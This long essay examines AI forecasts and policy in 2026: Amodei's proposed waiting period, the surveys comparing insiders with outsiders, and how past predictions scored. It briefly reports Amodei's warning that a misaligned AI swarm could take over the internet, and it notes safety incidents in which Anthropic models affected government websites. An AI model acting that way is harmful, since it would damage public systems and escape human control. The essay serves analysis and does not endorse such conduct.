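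Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version of the wait. It will hold each new frontier model for 14 days before using it to improve successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay and that it let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

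### How a warning could defeat itself

Anthropic's postponement is the clearest example here of a warning followed by a delay. Amodei said that fast progress was dangerous, and his company then slowed part of its work, citing that danger. But he controls both the warning and the response, and he could have postponed the training without publishing anything. The essays show that his beliefs affected Anthropic's schedule, but those beliefs will affect other developers' schedules only if they persuade rivals or lawmakers.

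A legal waiting period would also slow progress less than its length suggests, because researchers could still use the older model while they waited. They lose only the difference between the two. If the wait lasts w days,

delay = w × (1 − old speed / new speed),

where each speed is the pace of research with the help of that model. The Straits Times reported that METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose the newest model doubles the pace of research and the one before it made research 1.5 times as fast. The old speed is then three quarters of the new one, and each generation arrives later by a quarter of the waiting period.

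| Waiting period | Delay per generation in this example | Most generations a year if each needs help from the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 15 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 22.5 days | 4 |

The last column shows why Amodei calls this a speed limit. The delay is small today, but it would approach the full waiting period if each new model were vastly faster than the last. A 90-day wait would then prevent dozens of generations from following one another within months, but a 14-day wait would still allow a new one every two weeks. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

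It would also be hard to tell whether Amodei's botnet warning had been self-defeating. He gave a six-month range for when a misaligned swarm might become capable of taking over the internet. In this example, a 90-day wait applied to three generations would add only about ten weeks, so the danger could arrive within his range with or without the law. Better security could prevent an attack without delaying the models.

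A warning can also speed up AI development. A rival may see a chance to overtake Anthropic if it slows down alone, and a government may take the warning mainly as a sign that AI is about to become very powerful. Vance responded to *AI 2027* this way. Amodei's plan is meant to avoid this problem by binding every developer, so its effect depends heavily on whether lawmakers act.

### Washington's response

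They have been slow to do so. A few days after the September essay, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) described urgent warnings from the industry and inaction in the capital. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

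Amodei gives the accord some credit because it recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed two weeks earlier. His essay may therefore have influenced government policy here, although the companies had their own negotiating power and the accord doesn't bind them. By early December, eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

That count covers only federal law. California already had a statute, SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Because it mainly requires disclosure, it has probably delayed few models, if any.

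The warnings have also annoyed some of the legislators whose votes a federal law would need. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported complaints from both parties that AI leaders switch between promising prosperity and predicting catastrophe, sometimes in the same appearance. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei to object to his "panic-inducing commentary". Anthropic had also lost some trust over its handling of safety incidents in which its models had affected government websites. Its leaders did not mention the incidents at the September gathering with Trump and told officials about them only in October. The company says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

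Anthropic then proposed a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step it had generally opposed, and that defined a catastrophe as 50 or more deaths. One of its senior policy officials later retreated from parts of the bill. The death threshold resembled definitions in existing state laws, but it provoked a backlash. Even if a forecast persuades lawmakers that they must act soon, they may not pass a bill if they distrust the company that drafted it.

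*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. That description fits politicians better than his competitors. On the day of his November essay, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global agreement to keep AI under human control. But not all of them endorsed Amodei's law, and supporting limits in general commits them to much less than accepting a particular one.

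### The dispute over motive

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large developer with one family of models can easily absorb. A small company might adapt dozens of models for different customers and could not afford the same process for each.

People who want much more regulation than Sacks does have related suspicions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. He was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump foolish for rejecting regulation but didn't want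 Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Others regard the warnings as marketing. Customers may infer that AI powerful enough to destroy humanity can also handle business tasks such as accounting. Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from current harms. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, but this is weak evidence that the warning attracted investors, because the company also published important results in cryptography that day and its shares had been volatile since they were first listed that month.

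Alexander rejects all these explanations. He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of mostly academic researchers, and names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, who both now campaign about AI's dangers. He also lists people who risked or gave up money when they left developers. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he risked losing shares worth $2 million, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

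This is good evidence that people can believe the warnings without profiting from them. But the outsiders aren't fully independent of the industry. Hinton had spent about ten years at Google, and several of the others learned what they know at AI developers. More importantly, Alexander's examples are mostly about whether AI is dangerous, while the forecasts are about timing. An academic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% hasn't endorsed Amodei's 6–12 months or any other date. Outside experts confirm a developer's timeline only if they have separately arrived at a similar one.

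Alexander also argues that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long recorded discussion about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried about how to make AI organisations cooperate on safety as their number grew. That is close to what he proposed nine years later. Hedley's presentation is similar evidence because it was internal, so it couldn't have been meant to impress customers or investors.

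These records make it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to raise Anthropic's share price. They don't show why he supports particular rules or chose a particular moment to publish. Someone can sincerely hold a belief for years and still prefer the version of a law that suits their company. The early records also don't support a precise date he first gave in 2026. Alexander and Sacks aren't neutral judges either. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, and Sacks is a venture capitalist who has invested in AI companies that regulation might affect.

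Alexander's last argument is that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots. Events in Washington give this some support, since the warnings have irritated both parties and haven't produced the law that would supposedly protect Anthropic from competition. Curi also cites a poll in which most Americans thought AI was bad for society. But a self-interested plan can fail, and the warnings might still impress investors or recruits while alienating voters.

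The proposals are better judged by their content than by the character of the people making them. Existing laws usually apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which would spare most of the small companies Sacks has in mind, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that these thresholds protect them from higher costs. Some safety advocates also want to cover small models that anyone can download and modify, and Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress agreed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that question. Willison notes that it didn't sign an open letter supporting downloadable models, and that it called for action against "industrial-scale" distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's. Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban on open models.

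The audits and evaluators in Amodei's proposed law would burden a small competitor more than Anthropic. The waiting period would burden Anthropic more than its competitors if it has the best model, because the developer with the best model loses the most by not using it. Anthropic has imposed both kinds of requirement on itself, but its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for all developers.

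## What surveys show about insiders and outsiders

If working at an AI company makes people expect faster progress, whether through inside knowledge, self-interest or the influence of colleagues, employees should give earlier dates for AI milestones than experts who work elsewhere. Researchers can check this by asking everyone the same question in a survey. Public statements can't show it, because most employees never publish a forecast and those who do choose what to predict.

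### Who sits on the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run such a survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports the results of its first three rounds. These rounds included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also surveys about 1,400 Americans from the general public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

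Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 worked for other large or well-funded AI companies or had contributed to leading models. The remaining 35 came from other lists or recommendations.

Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Some ask for the probability of an event, and others for a range, such as the values the forecaster thinks the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Experts receive $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and can win prizes for accuracy. The scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 90%.

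### Industry staff and other experts

The four groups of experts gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of groups on questions whose answers clearly indicated faster or slower AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is weak evidence of real differences because the same people answered many related questions, so the tests aren't independent.

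This is some evidence against the idea that everyone in the industry expects much faster progress, but it is weak evidence about the leading developers. Suppose only the 20 people at the five leading companies thought differently, and the other industry members thought like the rest of the panel. The 20 are about a quarter of the industry group, so the group's average would move by only about a quarter of their difference. By a standard calculation, comparing 76 industry members with 76 computer scientists gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. The 20 would have to differ from everyone else by about 1.7 standard deviations to create a gap that large.

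One LEAP question asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert forecast was 18%, and their individual forecasts had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The comparison might therefore have missed a difference even if the 20 had averaged more than 40%.

Comparing the 20 directly with the 263 experts from outside the industry would work better. That test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.65 standard deviations, or 10 points on this question, which is still large. With a gap that size, a random employee of a leading company would give a higher forecast than a random outside expert about 68% of the time. For comparison, a random expert gave a higher forecast than a random member of the public about 65% of the time. So even if all 20 answered, the test could easily miss a difference as large as the one between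 experts and the public. Some may not have answered, since only 57 industry members took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

People at leading developers were also less willing to join, making up 18% of those LEAP invited but 8% of those who responded. The survey took the median expert 44 minutes and paid $167, which gives an OpenAI employee with over a million dollars in shares little reason to take part. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the developers' staff who did respond, the overall results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for a difference between employees who answer surveys and those who don't, and the tests comparing groups didn't use the weights.

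### Predicted votes reported as probabilities

Murphy and colleagues also found that leaders of AI companies expected much faster progress than the median expert did. They wrote that the leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. This slightly oversimplified the leaders' views, since Hassabis said in August 2025 that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. They compared the panel's forecasts with such claims by using a question about three scenarios for the end of 2030.

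In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human programmer, finds new cancer cures and does years of research in days or weeks. In the original paper, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

Critics objected that the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that LEAP offered nothing slower. Someone who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" as the closest match. The institute agreed that it should have described each scenario as the one that *best matched* reality, since none had to come true in full.

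A second, more serious objection was that LEAP had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" should answer 23% for "rapid", despite seeing no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Another forecaster who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will should also answer 23%.

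The institute asked about votes because it can't pay people for accuracy on a question as vague as "how fast was progress?" unless something settles the answer, and a later vote by the panel does. By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction weakens one comparison between experts and leaders, but the gap remains. For example, the median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, while Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. These forecasts don't directly contradict each other, because Amodei was describing a possible outcome and the median expert was giving a central estimate.

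### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question on when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system could cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

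LEAP again used the panel as judge, this time asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert gave 80%. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, a condition news reports could easily drop by writing "experts expect AGI by 2050". Someone who held all the median views would see a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The panel would also have to recognise AGI, so anyone who expected a long argument over whether a system qualified should have given a later date than they expected for the system itself.

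In the first three waves, superforecasters usually expected less progress than experts when the two groups disagreed. In the eighth wave, they expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. For a nearer milestone, an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more, their median forecast was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

LEAP didn't ask for an AGI date in 2025, so the only measure of change is a question about AI's impact by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. About three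 quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

The next two waves, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked what would follow from slow or rapid progress and gave no new AGI date. The 2050 estimate therefore predates the acceleration that Amodei described in September. Expert estimates can quickly become outdated. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

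### How much the wording matters

The surveys by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, are much larger but cover only researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants. Some were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every *occupation*. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast for each question reached 50%.

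| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that people in the occupation group first had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Another is that the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

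The question's format also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues gave half the participants a probability, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take to reach that probability. They gave the others a number of years and asked for the probability. In 2023, answers to the first format put a 50% chance of AI that could do every task 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away.

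Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. The choice between two reasonable question formats therefore changed the forecast more than an unusually eventful year in AI did. A gap of ten or fifteen years between an insider's date and a survey's date could come entirely from how the question was asked.

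### Who joins the industry

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. If one in five AI researchers expects AGI within ten years, and these researchers are three times as likely as the others to join a developer, they will make up 43% of its recruits. The developer's staff will then expect AGI sooner than other researchers do, even if nobody learned anything on the job or exaggerated for money.

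Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows how much a survey's results can depend on who is asked. Of the forecasters it describes, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date from Grace and colleagues for almost the same milestone was 17 years later. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since Grace's participants answered in October 2023, but the forecasters Epoch AI describes were also unusually worried. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

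Amodei fits this account, since he was discussing superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. His early interest doesn't make his timeline wrong, since people may join a field early because they saw sooner than others where it was going. But agreement among a developer's employees is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them may have agreed before they arrived. Selection can also work in the other direction, as when Kokotajlo left OpenAI and later wrote *AI 2027*.

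The outsiders on LEAP aren't a random sample either. Many of them study AI for a living, and 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving less weight to people with these ties did not meaningfully change the overall results. But if insiders and outsiders both chose their work partly because they take AI seriously, comparing them will understate how unusual the insiders are.

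LEAP could eventually separate selection from learning, because it is due to survey the same people for at least three years. If panellists who join a developer already had short timelines, that points to selection. If their timelines shorten after they join, and by more than those of similar people who stayed elsewhere, they have probably learned something or absorbed their colleagues' views. The panel has so few developer employees that it would need many more recruits to distinguish these explanations.

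### Public remarks and survey answers

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this beside a forecast from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. One person could hold both views, because an AI might be able to build its successor while a shortage of chips kept growth from tripling. Clark also made his forecast after nine more months of progress.

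The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says Amodei gave a 25% chance of human extinction in the next few decades, compared with the experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The experts were considering an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Amodei, in 2025, gave his figure for things going "really, really badly", which could include a lasting dictatorship that kills far fewer people. He and the experts probably disagree, but not necessarily by a factor of twelve.

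A leader's remark and a panellist's answer would measure different things even if both used the same definitions. Leaders choose when to speak and what to predict, often in front of investors, recruits or officials, and journalists repeat their boldest lines. Panellists answer a question someone else wrote and can lose prize money by exaggerating. Reporting only the median also leaves out the panellists who agree with the leaders. A fairer test would be to have Clark or Amodei complete the same survey as the panellists and compare their answers with the full range.

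The panel isn't a fully independent check on what leaders say, because leaders' forecasts have made some panellists more optimistic. In 2025 LEAP asked whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Among experts who thought this likely, the most common reason was that Hassabis had said Google DeepMind was close to solving one. Experts who thought it unlikely mostly didn't mention his claim, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk.

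## How past forecasts have scored

Anyone deciding whether to trust Hassabis or a superforecaster will want to know whose earlier forecasts came true. To be scored fairly, a forecast needs a date and a test fixed before the result is known. The scorer should grade every forecast on a list, because people remember famous misses better than dull successes. The scorer should also note whether the forecaster controlled the result, since a company that hits its own target may have worked hard rather than predicted well.

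The score can vary greatly depending on which predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website, collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. State of AI Report (2026) covers every prediction in an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true and 13 partly did, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. Benaich's team grades its own predictions, but it leaves the original wording unchanged and gives a reason for each verdict.

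AGI timelines have almost no track record. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Most of the evidence therefore comes from shorter-term forecasts about tests, software and companies.

### Outsiders expected too little

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI then achieved:

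| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One surprise wouldn't prove much, since an event with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though not as strong as they look, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong.

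The AI experts did better than the superforecasters here, but perhaps only because they expected faster progress and AI did advance quickly. Climate experts also expected faster progress in their field's technology than the superforecasters did, but it advanced slowly, so their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

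Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend formula. The people who did well on these questions didn't share any particular view about the risks humanity faces by 2100, so we can't yet use short-term records to decide whom to believe about the long term.

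#### The Millennium Prize problems

In August and September 2025, experts and superforecasters in the LEAP (2025) survey estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven since the prize began in 2000. The median expert gave 20.4% by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report an expert median of 60%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives 81% for the most optimistic quarter of experts and 30% for the least optimistic quarter.

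AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within about 14 months. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that smooth solutions to the equations for fluid motion can break down at a point called a singularity. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. Independent mathematicians verified the proof with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

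Even so, LEAP's 2030 question could formally resolve as "no". A problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, says so. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2027, the institute could recognize it in 2029 at the earliest. The institute took seven years to recognize the only previous solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, and the same delay would push recognition to 2034.

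Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's part "likely could not have been produced without the AI". That could be hard to establish for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Someone who gave low odds for 2030 because of these rules may have made a good forecast, but someone who did so because the mathematics seemed too hard for AI did not.

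Other forecasts have clearer results. In a later LEAP survey, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but the question had only 17 forecasters and required the AI to work independently.

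OpenAI's own staff were surprised too. The company set its agents to work on all six open problems on 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI eventually ran up to 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. The rumours seem to have hastened the attempt, a small example of beliefs about rivals speeding up a result.

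Hassabis's forecast was more accurate than nearly everyone's. At the start of 2025 he said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI solved one about 20 months later. He was nearly right about what AI could do and when, but wrong about which company would do it, the part he had most control over. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, had given Hassabis's remark more weight than any other evidence when he forecast a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the median.

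#### Time horizons

Before LEAP's 2026 survey closed, AI had nearly reached the time horizon that experts forecast for the end of the year. Panellists forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by then, as measured by METR. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

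So AI had already made more than four fifths of the gain that the median expert expected by December. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from then, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year. The median forecasts will be close only if progress slowed sharply after May, which is hard to believe given the autumn's results in mathematics.

### A fixed list of insiders' forecasts

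In Todd's scoring of forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. He suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he also marks his own forecasts as too slow.

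The table applies a stricter test to five well-known statements. Because all five are bold, they are better evidence of how bold forecasts go wrong than of how often insiders are wrong.

| Forecast | Due | Speaker's control over the result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | "Three to six months", so by September 2025 | High at Anthropic, low elsewhere | Missed |
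| Altman, January 2025: "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | High over releasing agents, low over employers | Impossible to fail because of "may"; doubtful without it |
| Musk, March 2024: AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Some, through xAI | Missed |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: AI "will outpace college graduates" | "By 2025/26" | Little | True on many tests, unclear at work |
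| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 | Little | Open |

Amodei made the forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and didn't say whose code he meant. He added that AI might be writing "essentially all" of it within 12 months. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That reading narrows a forecast about programming in general to the people most likely to use Claude. In June 2026 he wrote that models did most of the programming at the big developers, so for those companies his forecast was probably too early by less than a year. The share of code is also a weak measure of how much work AI has taken over, because someone still has to decide what the program should do and check that it does it.

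In a blog post, Altman wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". Programmers were using agents heavily by the end of that year, and a generous judge could say that those agents had joined the workforce. But Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still saw no effect on the economy as a whole. AI Forecast Ledger shortens the claim to "AI agents join the workforce in 2025" and marks it as missed. That verdict is defensible for the shortened claim, but events could not refute the original because Altman said only that it "may" happen.

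**Musk** gave himself more time in an interview the following month, when he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would "probably" arrive "next year, within two years". That moved the deadline to April 2026. A computer became better than any human at chess in 1997, so the forecast is interesting only if "smarter" means better at nearly everything. No AI had reached that standard by either date.

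**Aschenbrenner** made many more predictions than the two in the table, and his most accurate ones were about the inputs to AI. He expected compute to grow about threefold a year and better algorithms to contribute about as much again, which is roughly what happened. Investment grew faster than he projected. AI revenue was slower to reach the $100 billion annual rate he sketched for mid-2026, although Anthropic's revenue alone was about $68 billion a year by the third quarter.

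His clearest mistake was about secrecy. He expected developers to keep their best algorithms secret and freely downloadable models to fall far behind, but the best downloadable Chinese models are only months behind the leaders. His forecast of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 isn't due yet.

Whether the claim about college graduates was right depends on what "outpace" means. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test based on professional tasks, GPT-5.4 did at least as well as a human professional about 83% of the time. Graders compare finished work, but a graduate in a job also has to find out what the boss wants, remember last month's decisions and fix mistakes.

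#### Scoring the speed of a scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade their own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing how fast each quantity changed with how fast it changed in the scenario. This is more informative than counting hits and misses. A score of 0.5 means progress was half as fast as in the scenario. The overall score was about 0.65 in February, and they raised it to about 0.75 in July after more data came in. At that speed, something the scenario places 12 months after its start would take 16 months.

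The result also depends on how they average the predictions. In February, weighting each category of prediction equally gave figures between 0.58 and 0.66, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They preferred the category figures, which were less flattering. The story was less accurate on politics. The Chinese government in the story has brought the country's AI companies together in one national effort by mid-2026, and there is no sign that this has happened.

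### Anthropic's date arrives

Anthropic forecast in March 2025 that "powerful AI" would emerge in "late 2026 or early 2027", which is about now. This AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work through long tasks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It could also use every interface available to a person doing digital work, and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

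The strongest evidence in Anthropic's favour comes from mathematics. Someone who proved the Riemann hypothesis would be among the most celebrated mathematicians in history, and OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for days. Claude worked with Alpöge on the Riemann proof, but the forecast allowed for an AI that asks people for help.

The evidence is weaker in other fields. A computer can check every step of a proof, which gives an AI a clear signal of success that is rare in biology or engineering. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing to finish more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and a highly capable employee would do much better.

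On this evidence, AI has met the standard in mathematics but not yet in "most disciplines". The forecast can't fail until early 2027 has passed, and Anthropic did not name a test or a judge. Anthropic also has some control over the outcome. Its decision to postpone pre-training its next model from November to January could delay the predicted result, possibly past that date.

### Developers' reports on themselves

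When Altman announced OpenAI's goal of a "research intern" by September 2026, he described it as "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips used for AI. He specified the hardware, but not what the intern had to do or how often it had to succeed. OpenAI later defined the goal, made the measurements and declared success, and no outside body judged the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, double the 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These are estimates for tasks that staff chose to give the agents, so the success rate could also rise because staff have learned what agents are good at, or fall because staff have started to trust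 them with harder work.

Claims about speed are even harder to check. Anthropic's staff estimated in an April 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Kokotajlo, who uses such surveys in his forecasts, thinks employees probably overestimate the effect and uses a figure of 2 instead. Even if coding were four times as fast, research as a whole wouldn't be. If coding takes up a quarter of a researcher's time and the rest of the job takes as long as before, the whole job takes 75% + 25%/4, or about 81% of the original time, which makes the researcher only 1.23 times as fast.

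Google DeepMind's experience fits that arithmetic. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company found its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, rose above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

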